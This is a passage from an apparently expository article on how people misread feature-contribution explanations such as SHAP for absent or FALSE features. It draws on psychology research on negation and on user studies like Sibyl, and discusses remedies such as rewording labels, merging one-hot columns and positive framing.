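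Patel put the ranges into the model's input, not into LIME's description of that input, so the experiment does not test LIME's default display directly. It does suggest that an analyst who finds different weights under two sets of cut points should repeat each explanation with several random samples before attributing the difference to the cut points, because a single run per setting cannot separate their effect from noise.

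## Do readers misread these explanations?

A contribution can describe the model correctly and still mislead a reader. In an invented example, a model gives each child a risk score. Having siblings lowers the score by 2 points, and 60% of the children in the background data have siblings. For an only child, the SHAP contribution of this feature is −2 × (0 − 0.6) = +1.2, so the chart shows "child has siblings: FALSE" with a bar of +1.2.

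The line means that this child has no siblings, and that this raises the score by 1.2 points compared with the average child. A reader who overlooks the word FALSE will conclude that siblings raise the risk, when in this model they lower it. A reader who takes FALSE to mean "does not apply" will wonder why the line has a bar. Even a careful reader may expect a sibling to lower this child's score by 1.2 points, when the model would lower it by 2.

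Psychologists have long known that people find negation and absence difficult, which makes errors like these likely. Researchers have much less often observed people reading actual explanations.

### Sentences with "not"

Clark and Chase (1972) reported the classic experiments on negation in *On the process of comparing sentences against pictures*. They timed participants as they read a sentence such as "Star isn't above plus" and judged whether it was true of a picture.

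Negative sentences are harder to process than positive ones, but the delay also depends on the correct answer. People confirm a true positive sentence faster than they reject a false one. With negative sentences the order is reversed, and *Verifying Negative Sentences* (2021) describes this as an often-reported finding. For a picture of a star above a plus, the pattern looks like this:

| Sentence | Correct answer | Typical speed |
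|---|---|---|
| Star is above plus | True | Faster of the two positive sentences |
| Plus is above star | False | Slower of the two positive sentences |
| Star isn't above plus | False | Faster of the two negative sentences |
| Plus isn't above star | True | Slower of the two negative sentences |

Clark and Chase explain the response times by a series of mental steps, each adding its own amount to the total. The reader puts the sentence and the picture into the same mental format and compares them. When the picture shows the star above the plus, "Plus isn't above star" takes a long time to verify because the reader has to reverse the answer twice. The mismatch between "plus is above star" and the picture changes the answer to "false", and the "isn't" changes it back to "true".

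"Child has siblings" does not match the child, so the reader also has to reverse that statement before connecting it to the bar. If the bar were negative, the reader would have to work out that the absence of one thing had reduced another. On Clark and Chase's account, each extra step should add time. However, the times in the table are for correct answers, so they are evidence of effort, not misunderstanding. The participants also had no bar to interpret.

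*Verifying Negative Sentences* notes that many linguists attribute the difficulty of negation to missing context. "The train isn't late" is easy to understand when people expected a delay, but odd otherwise. Explanations usually provide no such context, so a reader who sees "bad=0" has had no reason to expect the word "bad" in the review.

The word "not" may also matter less than the absence itself. Eerland (2012), in *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making*, describes an experiment by Kaup and Zwaan with sentences such as "Mary wished she had baked bread but not cookies", where "not" applies to the cookies although Mary actually baked them. Half a second after reading, people had "bread" more readily in mind, but after a second and a half it was "cookies". In the longer run, people kept in mind what was present in the situation, even when the sentence negated it. If this carries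 over to explanations, an absent feature could be hard to keep in mind even when the wording contains no negation.

### Learning from what is missing

People learn more easily from the presence of something than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Jenkins and Sainsbury discovered it in pigeons in the late 1960s. The birds learned faster when the presence of a signal, such as a blue light, meant they could get food than when its absence did.

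In 1980, Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported a strong effect in all six of their experiments with college students. In Eerland's description of one experiment, each card had four symbols, and students had to work out from feedback which cards were "good". They quickly found the rule when a particular symbol marked the good cards, but were virtually unable to find it when the good cards were those without the symbol. *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature in Feature-Positive and Feature-Negative* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986) used a subtler cue, a pair of matching letters on one side of a card. In the first experiment, adults needed significantly fewer trials when the rule depended on the cue's presence than when it depended on its absence.

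Students in these experiments had to discover a rule, whereas an explanation lists the features that mattered. The results therefore apply most directly to someone who reads many explanations to learn how a model generally behaves. That person would probably notice that "awful" lowers the rating sooner than they would notice the equivalent fact that texts without "awful" get higher ratings.

The effect is not inevitable. Eerland also describes experiments by Agostinelli, Sherman and colleagues (1986), in which people decided whether a line drawing was the same as one they had seen earlier. People who had not expected a test were better at noticing additions, while those who knew a test was coming were better at noticing deletions. The researchers attribute this to the forewarned group using the first drawing as its standard and checking the second against it. People with a clear standard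 in mind can evidently notice a missing part. For a SHAP chart, the standard is the average case, which the film-review chart discussed earlier does not show.

### Evidence that investigators looked for and did not find

The closest parallel to reading an explanation comes from research on legal decisions, where people read what investigators did or did not find and then reach a judgement. In *Out of sight, out of mind* (Eerland, Post and colleagues, 2012), 63 psychology students read a case file about a man accused of physically abusing another man, and then 32 sentences about further investigations. In one version of a sentence, the suspect's fingerprints were present on the victim, and in the other they were absent. No student saw both versions of the same sentence.

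Half of the investigations looked for incriminating evidence, such as fingerprints. The other half looked for exonerating evidence, such as another possible cause of the victim's injuries. Afterwards, the students rated the suspect's guilt, wrote down every sentence they could remember, and listed the information they had used in their decision. These are the average shares of the sentences in each group:

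| Investigation looked for | Evidence was | Recalled | Used in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating evidence | Present | 29.4% | 21.3% |
| Incriminating evidence | Absent | 28.8% | 12.9% |
| Exonerating evidence | Present | 39.2% | 19.6% |
| Exonerating evidence | Absent | 19.7% | 8.2% |

Students remembered present exonerating evidence twice as often as absent exonerating evidence, but they remembered present and absent incriminating evidence about equally often. They reported using absent evidence less often than present evidence for both types, and forgetting does not fully explain this. They reported using about 60% of the present evidence they remembered and about 44% of the absent evidence they remembered, based on the averages in the table. Eerland and colleagues confirmed the difference with a statistical test of each student's ratio of used to remembered evidence.

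An eye tracker also showed that the students took slightly longer to read sentences about absent evidence. Eerland and colleagues report a difference of 24 milliseconds, but the average viewing times they list differ by about 48 milliseconds for each third of a sentence. Their software may have coded absent and present evidence as −1 and +1, which would make the reported figure half the actual difference, as it did for the word "bad". Even the larger figure adds only about 0.14 seconds to a sentence that takes over three seconds to read, so slow reading is a much smaller problem here than the neglect of absent evidence afterwards.

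More careful reading did not remove the difference in memory. In a follow-up with 56 students, half read each sentence once and the other half read each one aloud three times. Students who repeated the sentences recalled 45% of the present evidence and 41% of the absent evidence, compared with 38% and 31% for students who read them once. Eerland also gave students a second task while they read, to test whether absent evidence puts a greater load on working memory, and found no support for this.

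Other studies suggest that the effect extends to people's judgements. Eerland and Rassin (2012) had law students judge the same case, with evidence that investigators had either found or failed to find. Finding evidence influenced the guilt ratings more than failing to find it, although Eerland and Rassin describe the effect as only partly confirmed. In *Presence bias and the insensitivity to the diagnosticity of nonidentifications* (2013), participants judged two outcomes of a police line-up that both suggest the suspect is innocent. They considered a witness picking out someone other than the suspect more informative than a witness picking out nobody.

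Giving less weight to an absence is often reasonable. As Eerland concedes, finding someone's DNA at a crime scene usually reveals more than not finding it. Similarly, in the one-word model, the absence of "bad" contributes only +0.6, while its presence contributes −1.4. But the bar in a SHAP chart already reflects this difference, so a reader who discounts the +0.6 further because the word is absent underestimates its contribution.

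None of these experiments on negation and absence tested feature contributions. Participants judged pictures, cards and evidence without being given a signed number for each item. A contribution bar might even help, because readers can see how much an absence counts instead of having to estimate it.

FALSE can also be ambiguous in a way the fingerprint sentences were not. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, an article about jurors, distinguishes negative evidence from missing evidence. Evidence is negative if the police test a defendant for gunshot residue and find none, and missing if they never run the test. Similarly, "Perpetrator named: FALSE" could mean that the caller named nobody or that nobody recorded a name. A data set may store both as 0, as in the earlier example of the skipped question about smoking, and then readers cannot tell which is meant.

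### Child-welfare screeners and a model with 461 features

The best-known complaints about FALSE values come from child protection. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. These screeners read reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. A team usually spends five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing facts that suggest higher risk against facts that suggest lower risk.

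The county was introducing a model that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years and converts the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. The model is a lasso regression with 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and court involvement. Some screeners first tried the model with only the score shown. One of the three teams wished it knew how the model produced the score, and ignored scores it disagreed with.

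Zytek and colleagues then built Sibyl, a program that displays each feature's SHAP contribution. A red bar pointing right means the feature raised the score, and a blue bar pointing left means it lowered it. In the version they tested, yes-or-no features appeared as a description followed by True or False. The list included all the features, many with a weight of zero or close to it.

They ran two studies with this program. The first had 12 participants with backgrounds in data science or social science and no screening experience. The second had 13 of the county's screeners. Participants watched a short video about the program and then worked through up to seven cases. Each case combined a real caller's description, with names changed, and artificial data for the model's features. Participants decided whether the county should investigate, rated their confidence in the decision and their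 trust in the model, and said which parts of the program had helped.

The contributions were by far the most popular part. Screeners called them helpful in 91.8% of 73 completed cases, and the other participants in 90.7% of 75. Another screen showed how the score would change if a True value became False or a False value became True, which directly answers the question about siblings. Screeners found that screen, together with a tool for changing other values, helpful in only 16.4% of cases.

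Participants still complained about the features. One wrote that "the 'true' and 'false' is hard to interpret" and suggested "no perpetrator named" instead. Others found the list too long, or were confused by features that described the same fact twice. The model received the child's age both as a number and as yes-or-no columns, such as "child is less than 1 year old", so the bar for an age group could be long while the bar for the age itself was short. As in the season example, the contributions of individual columns can mean little on their own even when their sum is meaningful.

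In another comment, a participant questioned a feature for two parents with a missing date of birth. Its long blue bar meant that it had lowered the risk score, but the participant could not imagine that it was protective. The participant had read the bar correctly and doubted the model's use of the feature, so a clearer label would not have helped.

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, looked back on this project and four others, in education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring. They concluded that most of the confusion and distrust among the screeners came from the features, not from the type of model or explanation. Their example of confusing wording is "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Screeners also doubted features that seemed unrelated to the risk, such as whether the family received food aid.

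"Role of child is sibling" is harder to interpret than "child has siblings" because it comes from one-hot encoding. If "child has siblings" is false, the reader knows the child is an only child, but if "role of child is sibling" is false, the reader has to search the list for the one role marked TRUE. Zytek and colleagues remark that one-hot wording takes additional time to parse. This seems very likely, but the remark is based on experience, since the Sibyl studies collected decisions, ratings and comments and did not measure reading times.

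The studies also did not test comprehension; participants never had to state what a bar meant. At least one person complained about the wording True and False and found it hard, but the complaint does not show whether anyone drew a false conclusion from the wording. The participants' decisions cannot show this either, because the artificial data had no real outcomes to compare the decisions with.

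The ratings of trust don't measure whether screeners misread the explanations. Zytek and colleagues asked the screeners what had made them trust the model more or less, and sorted 53 of the answers by theme. The most common reason for trusting it, given in ten answers, was that the score agreed with the screener's own judgement. Only two answers gave confusion about the information as a reason for distrust, and the one quoted in the paper concerns discrepancies between the caller's report and the program. These answers do not contradict the conclusion that features caused most of the confusion, which also draws on a year of interviews and observation, but they do mean that nobody can quantify how much of the confusion features caused.

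### Negative scores and negative values

A smaller study did record wrong answers. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tested explanations based on weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true to the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. It is positive if the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative if the evidence counts against it.

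For example, suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever, and 40% of people without flu do. Using natural logarithms, a fever has a weight of log(0.8/0.4) = +0.69 in favour of flu, and the absence of a fever has a weight of log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. Absent symptoms therefore get their own scores, as absent features do in SHAP.

The participants were ten people who work with machine learning, chosen at random from 41 volunteers. They had between 1 and 20 years of experience, but their average familiarity with weight of evidence, which they rated themselves, was 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 7. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they used the explanations to answer questions about a random forest that sorts news articles into six categories, such as "Lifestyle" and "Business". The model uses 59 features, including an article's length and whether its language is positive or negative.

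Participants thought aloud as they worked. Some questions were about which aspects of an article had contributed most to the prediction, and others were about why the model had not chosen certain categories. The researchers marked the answers against a key that two of them had written in advance, so this study, unlike the Sibyl studies, could detect mistakes.

Most participants understood the general idea of weight of evidence, but some confused negative scores with negative values of the input features, which led two of the ten to give incorrect answers in the main task. In a hypothetical case, an article with gloomy language might have a sentiment value of −0.3 and a score of +1.2 in favour of "Business". A reader who confuses the two numbers will count the gloomy language as evidence against "Business", although the positive score means that it supports that prediction.

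Standardised numbers, such as the humidity in the bicycle example, create the same difficulty. The reader has to distinguish the signs of the value, the weight and the contribution, and the news study shows that even professionals who have just completed a tutorial can confuse two signs.

Ten participants are too few to estimate precisely how common the mistake is. Two of them made it, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. People without technical training might make it more often, but practice might help, since these participants were using an unfamiliar kind of score. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues noticed that those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to answer more accurately.

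The study also suggests that readers can struggle with a concept without misreading the explanation. Seven of the ten participants had trouble in the tutorial with prior probabilities, the chances of each category before one considers the article. Yet participants later correctly answered questions for which those probabilities were relevant. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the information indirectly, for instance through the class probabilities on the screen. They compare this with a finding by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) that data scientists struggle to explain the concepts behind SHAP but still find it useful.

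### Does the format make a difference?

In *Impact of Explanation Techniques and Representations on Users' Comprehension and Confidence in Explainable AI*, Delaunay, Galárraga and colleagues (2025) tested feature contributions, rules and counterfactuals (descriptions of how an input would have to change to get a different prediction). They presented each as a graphic or as text, in two subject areas. The type of explanation mainly affected how well people understood it, while the graphical presentation affected how confident they were.

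If a chart can change people's confidence without a matching change in their understanding, then the confidence ratings and the 90% approval in the Sibyl studies cannot show how well people understood the explanations. Delaunay and colleagues varied the type of explanation and its presentation, but not whether a feature was present or absent. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether absent features cause people to misunderstand a list of contributions.

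### The missing experiment

None of these studies separately tests how readers interpret an absent feature with a positive contribution. The Sibyl participants saw features marked False, but among hundreds of other lines, and they weren't asked what those features meant. The two wrong answers in the news study concerned negative values. A negative value, such as a sentiment of −0.3, doesn't mean that the feature is absent, as "bad=0" does for a review without the word "bad".

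Few studies directly measure how well people understand features of any kind. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers, published since 2015, that mention interpretable features, and found only one that measured interpretability directly in a study with users. Its 35 participants received the definition and formula of each feature and had to calculate its value for new data. This tests whether people can calculate a feature's value, but not whether they understand the bar beside it in an explanation.

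In a simple experiment, readers could see the same prediction with one line varied, so that the feature is either TRUE or FALSE and its bar is either positive or negative, but always the same length. They would then answer questions with correct answers. For the only child, these could include whether the score would rise or fall if the child had a sibling, and whether the model generally treats siblings as a risk. If FALSE causes misreading by itself, readers should make more mistakes on both lines marked FALSE. If the conflicting signs cause it, the mistakes should be concentrated on the line that combines FALSE with a positive bar.

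The experiment would need about 80 readers for each version of the line to detect a rise in the error rate from 20% to 40% by the usual statistical standards. The two Sibyl studies had 25 participants in total. A further version could replace "child has siblings: FALSE" with "only child" to test whether the wording causes the mistakes. If the mistakes remained, the hidden comparison with an average child would be the more likely cause.

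## Can better wording and grouping remove the confusion?

The number in "child has siblings: FALSE, +1.2" is correct, but the label is awkward. A developer can reword the label, combine the line with related ones, or change the chart to explain the opposite outcome. None of these changes alters the model, and most leave the contributions unchanged.

### Undoing the encoding for display

Developers convert data into a form that suits the model, and explanation software then shows people that same form. Zytek and colleagues call it the model-ready feature space, which contains the columns after one-hot encoding, standardisation and filling in missing values. They contrast it with the interpretable feature space, which holds the same information in a form that people can use to make decisions. They propose keeping both, so that the model uses the model-ready features and the explanation displays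 the interpretable ones. Developers who are debugging the model usually still need the model-ready features.

A feature needs more than plain English to be interpretable in their sense. It is "readable" if it avoids unfamiliar codes, as in "Mother is missing date of birth" rather than "M_miss_DOB". It is "human-worded" if it is also phrased as its users would say it. "Gender is male: TRUE" is only readable, and rewording it as "gender: male" makes it human-worded too. The child-welfare screeners likewise preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE".

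This kind of rewording changes the sign of a feature's weight but not its contribution. For the only child, the absence of siblings contributes +1.2. If the feature is reworded as "has no siblings", its weight is +2 instead of −2 and its average is 0.4. Its value for this child is 1, so it also contributes 2 × (1 − 0.4) = +1.2. A developer can therefore reword the lines of a SHAP chart without changing the numbers, but in a chart of weights the sign has to change with the wording.

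A display can similarly undo a mathematical transformation and show the original value. Standardised humidity of −1 can appear as "humidity: 40%", with the same contribution of +30 rentals. If the model uses the square root of a value, the display can show 9 instead of 3. The contribution again stays the same, but the weight on the square root can't be converted into a single weight per unit of the original value. If that weight is 2, raising the value from 9 to 10 adds 0.32 to the output, but raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.10.

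Other transforms combine several inputs, and these do lose information. Zytek and colleagues illustrate them with data on 30-metre squares of forest:

| What the model receives | What the reader could see | Is anything lost? |
|---|---|---|
| "Area is Rawah": TRUE, and FALSE for three other areas | Area: Rawah | No |
| Standardised elevation of 0.784 | Elevation: 3,179 m | No |
| Water 450 m away horizontally and 56 m vertically | Distance to water: 453 m | The two separate distances |
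| One of many soil types | One of eight geological zones | The soil type |
| Three measures of sunlight at different times of day | Light level: high | The time of day |

Adding the contributions of the horizontal and vertical distances gives a correct total for "distance to water". But a metre of vertical distance may affect the prediction more than a metre of horizontal distance. Two squares that are both 453 m from water could then get different contributions, and the reader could not see why.

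Combining features can also hide an important contribution. Zytek and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime and assigns black people a higher risk. A developer could include race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". If race contributed +0.20 for someone and the other factors contributed −0.20, the chart would show zero for the combined feature.

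Ranges need similar care. The screeners often relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager, which reflect how children develop. Zytek and colleagues recommend meaningful ranges like these over ranges of equal width, such as an elevation of 2,525 to 3,192 m. But if a model was trained on the equal-width range, the display can call it "subalpine" only if the two ranges have the same boundaries.

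Rewording cannot remove some of the confusion, because it starts before the data are encoded. "Perpetrator named: FALSE" may mean that no perpetrator was named in the call or that the information is missing from the records. Changing it to "no perpetrator named" assumes the first meaning without evidence. Zytek and colleagues suggest marking values that software has filled in, after experts who monitor satellites asked which of their data were real. This works only if the data set still records which values were missing.

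Some absences also have no positive name. "Only child" avoids the negation in "no siblings", but there is no everyday term for a review that does not contain the word "bad".

### Merging the columns of a category

One-hot encoding causes a second problem, because it spreads one fact over several lines. Take an invented credit model that scores applicants and receives their housing as three columns. For a home owner, the SHAP chart might contain these lines:

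| Line in the chart | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Housing is own = 1 | +0.10 |
| Housing is rent = 0 | +0.25 |
| Housing is other = 0 | −0.05 |
| **Merged: "housing: own"** | **+0.30** |

The longest bar is for something the applicant does not do, although all three lines follow from the single fact that the applicant owns a home. Merging them replaces three numbers with their sum, so the chart's total does not change.

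For a linear model, the merged number is also more meaningful than its parts. In the earlier bicycle rental example, the sign beside "Spring = 0" depended on which season the modeller had left out, but the total for the season did not.

Adding up works only for contributions, because the sum of the weights depends on which column the modeller leaves out. In the bicycle example, the season weights add up to +8,000 without winter and −8,000 without summer, although the two models make identical predictions. Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*, a tutorial for the Python library alibi, nevertheless adds up the weights of a logistic regression to get "a single coefficient" for each category. Its figure of 3.21 for marital status therefore does not describe the effect of any one marital status.

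The same tutorial demonstrates two correct ways of merging. The regression predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data have 12 features, which become 49 columns after encoding. In the first approach, Kernel SHAP calculates a value for each column, and the software adds up the values of columns that encode the same feature. In the second, the software treats those columns as one feature from the start, so it always reveals or hides them together. Seldon applied both approaches to 128 people, and both ranked the 12 features in the same order.

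A logistic regression should produce that agreement, because it adds up its columns on the log-odds scale. When a model combines its inputs in more complicated ways, the two approaches can disagree. Consider a decision tree that first splits on whether an applicant owns a home. For applicants who don't, it splits on whether they rent, and for renters, on whether their income is low. It adds 30 points of risk for renters with a low income and nothing for anyone else. Suppose the applicant rents and has a low income, and the background data consist of one home owner with a high income.

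The extra 30 points appear only once SHAP has revealed all three columns. Whichever column comes last gets the full 30, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each receives +10. If housing is a single feature, there are only two features to reveal, so each is last half the time and receives +15.

| | Separate columns, then added | One housing feature from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Owns = 0 | +10 | |
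| Rents = 1 | +10 | |
| Housing in total | +20 | +15 |
| Low income | +10 | +15 |
| All features | +30 | +30 |

With separate columns, housing looks twice as important as income because the tree needs two tests to identify a renter. SHAP also gives the tree an impossible applicant, who both owns and rents the same home, when it has set "rents" to 1 but still takes "owns" from the background. Treating the columns as one feature avoids both problems, so it is better for readers who think of housing as one fact. A developer who wants to know which columns the tree uses may prefer the separate values.

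According to Seldon, grouping can also make the estimates less variable, but it saves little time. By default, Kernel SHAP draws 2,048 samples plus two per feature, or 2,146 for 49 columns and 2,072 for 12 features. Another option is to give the explanation method the original table and encode it inside the model, as in the mushroom example with LIME. The tutorial reports that this gives the same results as grouping.

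A merged contribution still depends on a reference value that the reader cannot see. "Housing: own, +0.30" compares this applicant with the average mix of owners, renters and others, so it does not mean that an owner scores 0.30 more than a renter.

The tutorial itself shows how easy it is to overlook the reference. It compares its estimates with "exact" SHAP values, and race drops from sixth place in the exact ranking to last in the estimated one. Seldon attributes this to the small background sample and the approximate method, but the code for the exact values multiplies each weight by the column's value without subtracting the average. The omission has little effect on the numerical columns, which are standardised and average about zero, but a large effect on race, because 89 of the 100 people in the background data are white. A white person gets the whole weight of the "White" column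 in the exact calculation, but only 11% of it when the average is subtracted. This omission probably explains much of the difference in rank, and neither way of merging would have corrected it.

Merging also has nothing to offer for features that were yes-or-no questions to begin with. "Child has siblings" has no other columns to join.

### Turning the chart round and labelling the bars

When a model has two possible outcomes, its prediction can be explained in terms of either one. In the earlier credit example, an income of €28,000 raises the risk of default by 0.12, from an average of 0.40 to 0.52. The chance of repayment is one minus the risk, so the same income lowers that chance by 0.12, from 0.60 to 0.48. Every contribution changes sign and keeps its size, and the weight of income changes from −0.10 to +0.10. The reader no longer has to work out that a shortage of something good increases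 something bad, because a low income now goes with a lower chance of repayment.

Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, tested two ways to make feature contributions easier to understand. The first, which they call positive framing, presents contributions in terms of the outcome that the user sees as positive, such as being eligible for a loan. The second uses labels that state the direction of each contribution in words, for example that a feature leads to 5% more eligibility. Participants judged how understandable the explanations were for loan applications and music recommendations.

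Positive framing made the explanations more understandable, even when the prediction was negative. Someone refused a loan would therefore be better served by a list of what raised and lowered their eligibility than by one of what raised and lowered their risk. Once the bars had labels, framing no longer affected understandability, although positive labels did better than negative ones. Of all the remedies here, positive framing and labels come closest to solving the problem of conflicting signs, and they take almost no effort to apply.

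However, the results only measure how understandable people found the explanations. Like the screeners' approval of Sibyl, they do not show whether people read the bars correctly. Hadash and colleagues also studied the direction of contributions in general, not absent features specifically.

In a list with many yes-or-no features, explaining the opposite outcome moves the confusing combination of FALSE and a positive bar from some lines to others. Suppose the child-welfare chart explained safety instead of risk. "Child has siblings: FALSE" would change from +1.2 to −1.2, so the absence of something protective would lower the safety score. But suppose the chart also included "parent has a criminal record", which raises the risk by 3 points and applies to 20% of families. When it is FALSE, it contributes 3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.6 to the risk, which is easy to accept. In the safety chart, the same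 line would show FALSE with a positive bar of +0.6.

Some models have no positive outcome to choose, such as one that sorts articles into "Business" and "Lifestyle", where neither category is better than the other. Screeners look for danger, so they may find a chart of risk more natural than a chart of safety.

Labels are more flexible because they apply to one line at a time. They can also include the comparison that bar charts usually leave out. A full label for the only child might read, "This child has no siblings. Compared with the average child in the data, this raises the score by 1.2 points." Readers might assume that having a sibling would change the score by the same amount, so the label could add, "With a sibling, the score would be 2 points lower." Screeners have hundreds of lines and only a few minutes for each case, so three-sentence labels are practical only for the few features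 that matter most.

Changing the type of chart appears to help less than changing the words. Collaris, Liang and colleagues compared bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots of the same contributions. In a waterfall plot, each bar starts where the previous one ended, so the reader can follow the sum from the average to the prediction. A force plot lines up all the contributions along a single axis. In two experiments with 546 participants in total, they found that bar charts and waterfall plots worked equally well, even though the questions tested the properties that waterfall plots emphasise. Force plots seemed to do worse. The participants' skills and experience made no difference to these results.

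### When the line is clear but the reason is not

In Amazon product reviews, the word "problems" is evidence that the review is positive. In a model that has learned this, the absence of the word makes a small negative contribution to the prediction. A careful label would be "The review does not mention problems, which lowers the predicted rating." This is easy to read and describes the model correctly, but most people would assume something had gone wrong.

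Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, explain why "problems" can predict a positive review. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". The model, a logistic regression on single words, ignored stop words (very common words, usually including "no" and "without"), so it used only "problems" from these phrases. The reverse happens with "fit", which predicts a negative review of car parts, because customers expect a part to fit and seldom mention it unless it doesn't.

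To find such words, Qu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five product categories, using 200,000 reviews per category. They then asked the language model BART which sentiment each of the most predictive words appeared to express. They counted a word as unintuitive if BART's answer conflicted with the regression or was close to undecided. BART's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements of 600 words. Developers could use the same check to find lines in an explanation that need more than a label.

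The main experiment had 300 participants, with 50 in each of six groups. Each participant saw four unintuitive words and had to judge whether each one pointed to a positive or a negative review. They also listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The groups had different tools to help them:

- no tool at all
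- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- common phrases containing the word, such as "no more problems" and "problems with", each with a few sample reviews
- a pie chart of the share of positive and negative reviews among those containing the word
- the pie chart together with the reviews
- the pie chart together with the phrases

Without a tool, participants chose the right sentiment for about half of the words, no better than guessing. In only about a quarter of cases, they chose the right sentiment and also accepted the word as strong evidence.

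Every group with the pie chart did significantly better on both questions, unsurprisingly, since the chart practically gives away the answer to the first. Participants who had only the chart found it hard to list valid situations, and did not rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than the group with no tool did. They knew the direction of the word's effect but not the reason for it, which the phrases supplied. Participants who saw the phrases, with or without the chart, were significantly more likely to list valid situations. Combining the chart with phrases or reviews gave the best results overall and did not increase the reported workload. None of the tools made participants more confident in their answers.

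A signed bar in an explanation, like the pie chart, gives a direction without a reason. The experiment suggests adding a few typical phrases to the lines that people are likely to find strange. For tables, the equivalent might be a few past cases, though Qu and colleagues tested only single words in reviews.

These additions need the training data, which is unavailable to a method that can only query a black-box model. They also explain why the model learned a pattern, but not whether the pattern fits a particular case. A review that begins "The problems started on day one" still gets a positive contribution for "problems", because the model cannot distinguish this use of the word from the one in "no more problems". The phrases can help a reader notice that the model is wrong about this review, but they cannot correct the error.

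Some strange features may be predictive only because of accidents in the training data. Qu and colleagues deliberately excluded words of this kind. The screener who doubted that missing dates of birth could protect a child may have found another such feature. The remedy then is to examine the model, because a better explanation would only make a doubtful pattern sound reasonable.

### Choosing features that people understand

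Developers can also deal with difficult features earlier, by asking people which features they understand and training the model on those. This changes the model as well as the display. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Explanations* with the Feature Understandability Scale, a questionnaire with eight items for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. People use it to rate how well they understand a feature, its measurement and its relation to the outcome. Reversing the average rating gives each feature a difficulty score from 1 (easiest to understand) to 5 (hardest).

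Rossberg and colleagues removed incomplete and very fast responses, which left ratings from 54 people for the features of two public data sets. One describes customers who may leave a telephone company, and the other contains medical measurements that may indicate whether a person smokes. Each feature received 13 to 14 ratings on average. From the ten most predictive features in each data set, the researchers kept the five that people understood best. For comparison, they trained models on the five most predictive features. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies for the two classes.

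| Data and model | Accuracy, most predictive five | Accuracy, best understood five | Average cost, most predictive five | Average cost, best understood five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2.15 | 1.84 |
| Customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% | 2.06 | 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2.56 | 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2.56 | 2.20 |

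The useful finding is that accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, though this comes from a single split of each data set into training and test data. The lower cost is much weaker evidence because the method was bound to produce it. The five best understood of ten features can never have a higher average cost than any other five of them.

The selection did not eliminate absent features. Each one-hot column had the same cost as its parent feature. "Contract" had the lowest cost in the customer data, so the selection favoured its columns. Among the five features, the number of category columns rose from four to five in the decision tree and from two to three in the random forest. The explanations contain phrases such as "contract category is not Month-to-month". Rossberg and colleagues recognise the problem and note that lay readers may not know how the encoding works.

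One of their sample explanations shows how misleading the wording can be. The decision tree predicts that a customer will stay, and the explanation includes "their techsupport category is not No". Most readers would conclude that the customer has technical support. But the same explanation lists the customer's category for streaming films as "No internet service". Technical support has the same third category in this data set, so the customer has no technical support either. "Technical support: no internet service" would have been shorter and clearer.

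The same explanation lists the customer's two-year contract as a reason for staying and the lack of a month-to-month contract as a reason against it. Rossberg and colleagues expect customers with month-to-month contracts to be more likely to leave, so the second statement is hard to believe. It could come from an odd interaction in the tree or a mistake in the program that turns SHAP values into sentences. Merging the columns would at least have replaced the two conflicting statements with one total for the contract.

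They consider merging but warn that it would make the explanation less faithful to the model. For SHAP values, that is true only in a limited sense, because the merged total is still exact and omits only how the model divided it between columns. Someone who wants to know whether the contract counted for or against the customer does not need that detail.

Undoing the standardisation also seems to have gone wrong. Another sample explanation mentions a "tenure of 6487.79", which would be about 540 years because the data set measures tenure in months. Errors like this can occur in any display that differs from the model's inputs, so developers need to check the converted values against the original table.

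Familiar words are not always enough. On the cost scale, "hearing (left)" ranked highest in the medical data, above specialised blood measurements, and "partner" ranked highest in the customer data. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people knew the words but not the measurement scale behind them. If so, a note on how the hospital measures hearing would help more than a new name for the feature. They have not yet shown the explanations to readers, but a study to do so is under way.

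## Should absent features and negative weights be left out?

Better wording and merged lines still leave the reader with everything the model counted. A more drastic remedy is to delete lines, either those for absent features or those for features with negative weights. If a review contains "awful" but lacks "masterpiece", the first rule deletes the line for "masterpiece", which has a positive weight, and the second deletes the line for "awful", which has a negative weight. Both rules would delete "bad = 0", although its bar is positive.

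### The case for a shorter list

Most words in a model's vocabulary are missing from any given text. If a model has a vocabulary of 15,000 words and a review uses 150 of them, a complete explanation has 14,850 lines about missing words. Most of those lines show weights close to zero because most words are rare. An explanation that only highlights words in the text leaves out these lines and shows each word in its sentence.

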